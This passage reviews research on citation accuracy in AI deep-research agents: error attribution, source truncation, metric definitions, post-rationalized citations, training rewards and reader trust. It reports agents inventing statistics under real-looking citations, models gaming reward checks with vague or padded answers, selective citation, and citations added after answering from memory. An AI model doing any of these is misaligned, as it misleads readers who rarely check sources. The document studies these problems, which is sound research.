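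Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested each of these components on what it had received. A component that accurately repeats an error from its input has made no mistake by this standard. Suppose Marrowby's orchestrator receives three notes: nitrogen dioxide fell by 30 percent (citing the monitoring report), traffic in the zone fell by a fifth (citing a traffic count), and asthma admissions fell by 12 percent (with no citation). It could make four kinds of error:

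| Error | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination: the input doesn't support the sentence | "Nitrogen dioxide fell by 40 percent," citing the monitoring report |
| Reliance on uncited input | "Asthma admissions fell by 12 percent" |
| Uncited output: the input had a source, but the sentence has none | "Nitrogen dioxide fell by 30 percent," with no citation |
| Insufficient citations: some of the needed sources are missing | "Nitrogen dioxide and traffic both fell," citing only the traffic count |

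GPT-5 mini made these judgements. As a check, human annotators classified 50 sentences from one system, and their labels matched the model's in 76 percent of cases (kappa 0.62).

The researchers applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open systems on *DeepResearch Bench* in May 2026. They used 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences or extracts per component for each question, which gave between 110 and 200 for each component. The table shows the percentage with errors:

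| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

AI-Q's planner, which the table leaves out, had an error rate of 22.0 percent. The components that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher extracted text accurately from single pages but was not accurate when it summarized all the results of a search together. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarized each page separately and made far fewer errors in their summaries.

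In the final reports, AI-Q supported 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed a source, MS-Agent 28.5 percent and TrajectoryKit 7.1 percent. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's.

Hirsch and colleagues then traced the errors in the final reports back to their source. They attributed 84.7 percent of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, although its researcher had a much higher error rate. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is the tracing method, which starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the whole sentence to the orchestrator's error.

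Hallucinations made up about 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11 percent in MS-Agent's and 95 percent in TrajectoryKit's. Most of the other errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, while the other two used stronger models for the orchestrator. The researchers suspect this explains the difference, but they did not test the same system with different models.

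These error types need different fixes. When the right source is already in its notes, the system can correct the citation without changing the claim, but when it has invented a figure, it has to find new evidence or delete the claim. If the reward for an unsupported sentence is zero in both cases, the agent can't tell from the reward which fix is needed.

The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q that required no training. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher agent's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5 percent to 69.7 percent with the extracts and 69.6 percent with the instruction, while report quality hardly changed. The recall gains could be noise, since each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. Citation precision also rose, from 87.6 percent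 to 94.1 percent with the extracts and 91.0 percent with the instruction.

### How much of each source the writing model reads

A model may also misrepresent a source because it received only the beginning of the text. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. He used the titles and abstracts of 63 research papers from 2025 as questions, and the model wrote a cited answer to each. In some runs it received the sources cited in the original paper, and in others it received the results of its own search.

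He also varied how many characters of each source the model could read. This table shows the share of cited claims that the source supported, and the share of the authors' references that the model cited:

| Characters per source | Support, authors' references | Support, search results | References cited, authors' references | References cited, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% | 62.5% | 40.3% |
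| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 39.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 39.6% |

When the same model read more of each source, support for its claims improved by 21 points with references chosen by a human expert and by 13.5 points with search results. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. At 1,500 characters per source, the model supported its claims about equally well with either set of sources. Reading more of each search result did not help it cite more of the expert's references, because the search had found only 43 percent of them.

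Chaganti gave the model more text from each source, whereas extra tool calls mostly add sources. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that more tool calls reduced support. An agent may do better reading a few pages thoroughly than skimming many, which also fits the low error rates of components that handled one page at a time. The three experiments used very different models, so this remains a hypothesis.

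Chaganti also tried to repair shorter answers after the model wrote them, by removing unsupported claims, rewriting those claims or changing their citations. Each method raised support from 43.7 percent to between 65.9 and 68.9 percent. But the share of the authors' references that the answers cited fell from 38.5 percent to between 26.7 and 29.9 percent.

The support figures cover only cited claims, and more than half the sentences had no citation. The figures come from one model with one random seed. A small classifier labeled whether each claim was supported, and nobody compared its labels with human judgments. Support also rose as the model read more when a second classifier did the labeling, although the two classifiers agreed on only 74.9 percent of claims. The first characters of a paper usually contain its title and abstract, so the gain might come from reaching the main text, not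 from the amount of text alone.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

An average of all these figures would be meaningless, because the studies divide different things by different totals. Imagine a report on Marrowby with 20 sentences that need a source. Fifteen have one citation each, three of those links are dead, and nine of the remaining 12 pages support their sentences. Each of these scores describes that report correctly:

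| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links that work | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Support among pages that open | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Support among all citations | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Support among all sentences that need a source | 9 of 20 | 45% |

Rao and colleagues measured something like the first score, and Hirsch and colleagues something like the last. The choice of score can change which agent ranks higher. According to Rao and colleagues, the citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench* assumes that a judge can open the cited pages. If dead links counted as failures, Gemini's agent would fall from 81.4 to about 66 percent and OpenAI's from 78.0 to about 70 percent, so OpenAI's would move ahead. These estimates are rough because one study counted links and the other counted cited claims.

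How researchers treat unreachable pages can matter even more. Links to Reddit, which limits automated requests, made up 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's citations in the larger test. The researchers checked some of these links by hand and counted them all as working, for a dead-link rate of 8.5 percent. Counting them all as dead would raise the rate to 26.7 percent. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by using the text that each system had saved when it opened the page.

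Uncited claims can have an equally large effect. *DREAM* (2026), another evaluation of deep research agents, gives two open systems scores of 4.78 and 1.03 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cite anything. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, still had the second-highest score for factuality. A measure that ignores uncited claims would have scored it only on the few citations it gave.

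Even the ranking of the same two models can reverse between evaluations. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 22.6 points when Onweller and colleagues checked support sentence by sentence, but in *DRACO*, Opus 4.5 scored 14.1 points lower on citation quality. Both results could be right, because a model may describe its sources accurately without citing the ones an expert wanted. The agents, tools and questions also differed. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research, warns that comparisons across benchmarks must account for the setting, the model version and the definition of each measure.

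### Why product comparisons cannot credit training

A citation reward is only one possible reason why one company's agent might cite more accurately than another's. The products differ in their underlying models, search tools and instructions, and companies may also filter links before showing them to readers. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may invent few links because it can cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the system to check.

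*DRACO* measured citation quality for two Claude models, each tested with ordinary search and code tools and inside Perplexity's agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.1 percent with the ordinary tools and 62.5 percent in the agent. Opus 4.6 scored 56.2 and 64.6 percent. Unless Perplexity used specially trained versions of these models, the gains came from the software around them. The 20.4-point gain for Opus 4.5 is nearly as large as the 22.5-point gap between the best and worst systems in the comparison.

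Onweller and colleagues removed some of these differences by running every model in the same agent, but the models still differ in size, training data and training methods. Claude Opus 4.5 might have done best because Anthropic rewarded accurate citations, because it is generally better at reading, or because it makes fewer claims that are hard to support. A poor result also doesn't show that a developer used no citation reward, since the model might have cited even less accurately without one.

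## Whether supported answers are truer and serve readers better

Even if a citation reward clearly improved an agent's citations, its answers might be no truer. The argument that they should be starts from two observations. Published sources are right more often than a model's guesses, and an agent that has to show a source for each claim gains less by inventing one. Let $s$ be the share of claims that the cited sources support, and let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the shares of supported and unsupported claims that are true. The share of all claims that are true is then:

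$$T = s\,t_1 + (1-s)\,t_0$$

If 95 percent of supported claims and 70 percent of unsupported ones are true, raising the share of claims that are supported, $s$, from 60 to 80 percent raises the share that are true, $T$, from 85 to 90 percent. CaRR's accuracy gains on questions with a known answer fit this argument, although the experiments didn't isolate the effect of its citation check.

The argument assumes that $t_1$ stays the same while training raises $s$. If the agent raised $s$ to 80 percent by citing weaker sources, and only 88 percent of its supported claims were true, $T$ would be 84 percent, slightly lower than before training. The formula also counts claims one at a time, so a report can score well and still mislead readers by what it leaves out.

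### Sources that are wrong or out of date

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people comparing anonymous answers by models with web search. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section, which had more recent information, to one that cited Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article may have supported every sentence that cited it. If so, DR Tulu's citation reward would have given those sentences full marks, because it ignores the cited passage's date.

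Training on old material can make this worse. DeepRubric's agent was trained partly on a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If an article in that copy named a mayor who left office in 2020, an answer calling her the current mayor would have counted as supported throughout training.

Outdated sources are easier to notice than false ones because pages often show their date. An agent might discover the mistake in the Marrowby press release by comparing it with the hospitals' own figures, but DR Tulu's citation reward gives no credit for that comparison.

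### Evidence from one side

Suppose three sound studies examined asthma admissions in Marrowby, and one found a fall while the other two found no change. A report that cites only the first study can have a perfect citation score, so the reward gives the agent no reason to look for the other two. A reader who opened every link in the report would find that each source supported its claim.

Nakano and colleagues warned of this problem with WebGPT in 2021, and Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of systems like DR Tulu. A rubric can require an agent to report contrary findings, but only if the model or person writing the criteria knows about them. The citation measures used to test DR Tulu and CaRR don't compare what an agent cited with the rest of the published evidence, so higher scores are not evidence that the agents' answers have become more balanced.

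### Citations added after the answer

A model can also answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a passage confirming this without having used it. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

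The researchers tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase, it had probably matched words instead of using the passage's content.

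When an answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if it came from a random document, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model and treated these results as a first step.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*). In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

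As a control, they also subtracted how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. This rate is zero if the original answer didn't cite that passage for the statement, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model then gives the original answer.

The control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases with the planted words, and in every case without them. Without the control, the first figure would suggest severe post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that the words came from, planting them raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their figure of 55 percent may include citations the model would have given anyway.

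Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. Their rewards depended on correct answers, and R-Search also earned credit for steps in its search. None earned anything for citing accurately. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences for which each model switched to a retrieved passage that it had not cited before:

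| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations detectably more faithful. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The samples were only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 7 points or more. That is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so the study could have missed a reduction of a quarter there.

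The rates are far below the 57 percent that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, but the two studies used different models, planted words and scoring. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and did not let it search, and an agent that chooses its own passages might use them differently.

Another possible explanation for the switches is that the models may have been following instructions, if carelessly. The prompt told them to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage contained some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

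A reader who wants to know the capital of Germany is no worse off if the model remembered the answer instead of finding it in a source. On a disputed question, however, a model that settles on an answer before searching can probably find a source that agrees with it, so the reader again gets one-sided evidence. The citation then gives the reader no reason to think the model would have changed its answer if the evidence had pointed the other way.

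A reward for support can't separate these cases, because its judge compares the claim with the passage and doesn't test what influenced the model. It might penalize the citation to the Batman cartoon, but it would fully reward the citation to the Heath Ledger article whether or not the model had used it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalizing a model whose citation follows the planted words. They have not tried this, and none of their agents was trained with a citation reward, so it is unknown whether such a reward makes citations more faithful.

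### Supported claims and correct facts in genetics

Shao and colleagues measured support and correct facts separately in a test they built with medical experts. GeneticDiseasesQA has 47 questions about 24 gene variants that cause disease. An agent has to combine evidence from biological databases, research papers and case reports to work out how a variant causes harm and which treatments might suit it. The researchers scored each report on four measures:

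- Final answer is the share of the facts identified by experts that the report contains.
- Evidence support is the share of cited claims that the source fully supports.
- Evidence quality records whether the report includes the type of evidence the question asked for.
- Evidence synthesis records whether the report discusses how its sources relate to one another.

DR Tulu did better on all four measures than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, when both had the same search tools. It also recovered more of the facts that experts considered necessary than Ai2 ScholarQA did. It was competitive with two larger systems, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with search, on the three measures of evidence, but it recovered fewer of the necessary facts than they did.

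A report loses credit for the final answer when it leaves a fact out, so the missing facts aren't necessarily errors. DR Tulu may have written fewer relevant claims rather than more false ones. Either an omission or a false claim could be serious for a doctor deciding whether a patient might benefit from a treatment.

The test doesn't show that the citation reward caused this pattern, because DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters and larger models such as GPT-5 can probably answer more genetics questions without searching. For systems that gave only links, the researchers checked answers against the whole linked pages, as they did on ScholarQA-CS2. This probably favoured those systems when the pages opened, which makes DR Tulu's result on support more impressive. But the 47 questions cover only 24 variants, so small differences between the systems could easily be due to chance.

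### Rewards that check other sources

A reward can also check an answer against documents that the model did not choose. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models this way to answer from memory, without searching or citing. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question by searching for the text of an existing answer to it. During training, a program selected the eight passages from these pages that best matched the model's new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole answer with the passages:

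$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it found no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They compared it with two other rewards in GRPO training: a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to estimate which answers people would prefer, so a higher score is better.

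| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality rating made long answers less accurate, which suggests that developers can't rely on a general reward for good writing to make reports true. VeriScore reduced errors but also made the answers less useful, because the models learned to add true but irrelevant statements or make statements too general to be wrong. DR Tulu's citation reward is also an average over claims, so it creates a similar incentive.

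The binary reward removed errors largely by making the model say less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the about 16 claims dropped per biography were wrong. Dropping mostly wrong claims is much better than the indiscriminate cutting that some support rewards cause, but a reader who wanted a full biography would still learn no more than before.

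On short questions, the model learned to say that it didn't know. After training, it declined to answer 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20 to 18 percent. When the researchers told it to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

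The model could also exploit this reward. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contradicted nothing. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10 percent, so the good AlpacaEval score is partly due to this rule.

Unlike a citation reward, this approach doesn't let a model pass by finding one page that agrees with it if other retrieved pages contradict it. But the check only detects contradictions, so the model isn't penalized for inventing a detail that none of the passages mention. The retrieved pages can also be wrong. Even the test of long answers didn't measure truth directly, because it counted a claim as correct if a different set of retrieved passages supported it.

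An all-or-nothing reward would be hard to use for research reports. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and each independently has a 90 percent chance of passing the check. Only 1.5 percent of reports would earn the reward. In about 89 percent of groups of eight reports, every report would score zero and GRPO would have no training signal. The agent could improve its chances by making fewer claims. DeepRubric's factual criteria are a milder version of the same idea, since the judge receives evidence that the agent did not select, but a report with an error loses only the credit for that criterion.

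### What readers prefer and trust

Accurate citations don't necessarily make an answer more appealing. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people assess answers from four commercial systems of early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. The cited sources fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence, a measure called citation precision. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision.

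Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains why usefulness fell as citation precision rose, because a copied sentence may not fit the question or the rest of the answer. The finding therefore doesn't mean that readers dislike accurate citations. A correlation this high is also more typical of averages for a few systems than of individual answers, and the four systems could differ in many other ways. The finding warrants caution about using citation precision as a sign of usefulness, but it doesn't establish how often the two diverge.

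Search Arena offers a much larger record of preferences. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 people used it. Miroyan and colleagues released 12,652 of their votes and estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its odds of winning a vote. To study citations, they had a language model check the cited pages in about 800 conversations and classify each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

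Users apparently gave irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If the model has its usual form, one more unit on the study's normalized scale multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every type, so people may have liked the extra content and ignored the links. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure citation quality by such votes. An agent trained on them could learn to add citations without checking that they support anything. Shao and colleagues took some of DR Tulu's training questions from Search Arena, but their reward came from judge models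 rather than user votes.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults to test whether citations themselves change what people think. Participants read AI-generated answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see references, and randomized whether those references were valid or invalid, for example because they were broken or invented.

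References increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the references caused the increase. But the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, police oversight, and whether AI will replace jobs.

The experiment measured trust in the answers, not whether people ended up with false beliefs. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake. Someone choosing a treatment might examine the sources more carefully than someone rating a page about inflation for a study.

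### How often readers check the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ten questions of their own. A chatbot based on GPT-4 replied in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a Google search had returned for the text of the answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

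Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8 percent). Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations (83 of 197) checked any during the session. The researchers recorded checks made with the mouse, which included hovering over a citation to reveal its address, so participants may have opened and read the cited pages even less often.

Participants again trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations increased trust no more than one did. But they trusted random citations less than valid ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between valid and invalid references. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of bad citation. An answer about the Moon might have a random link to a page about football, and the address alone could reveal the mismatch. An invented reference on the right topic looks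 plausible until someone tries to open it. Most unsupported citations in recent systems have working links to relevant pages, so readers are probably even less likely to notice them.

In this experiment, a separate program found even the valid citations by searching for pages that matched the answer the chatbot had already written. Participants trusted these citations although the chatbot had never used them, so readers' trust in a citation is not evidence that it is faithful.

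People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Distrust may have led them to check, or what they found on the cited pages may have lowered their trust. The experiment randomized the citations but not the checking, so it can't separate these explanations. Li and Aral found that when an answer had references, people clicked more and spent more time on it. References can therefore encourage some checking, but evidently not enough to stop invalid references from affecting trust in their experiment.

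If readers seldom check citations, they depend on the agent to get them right, which is a practical reason to reward citations that support the agent's claims during training. But citations increase trust whether or not they are sound, so an agent that learns to cite more may gain more trust than its accuracy deserves. None of these four reader studies compared agents trained with and without a citation reward. Researchers could do so by giving people reports from two such agents on questions with known answers, then testing what the readers believe and how confident they are.
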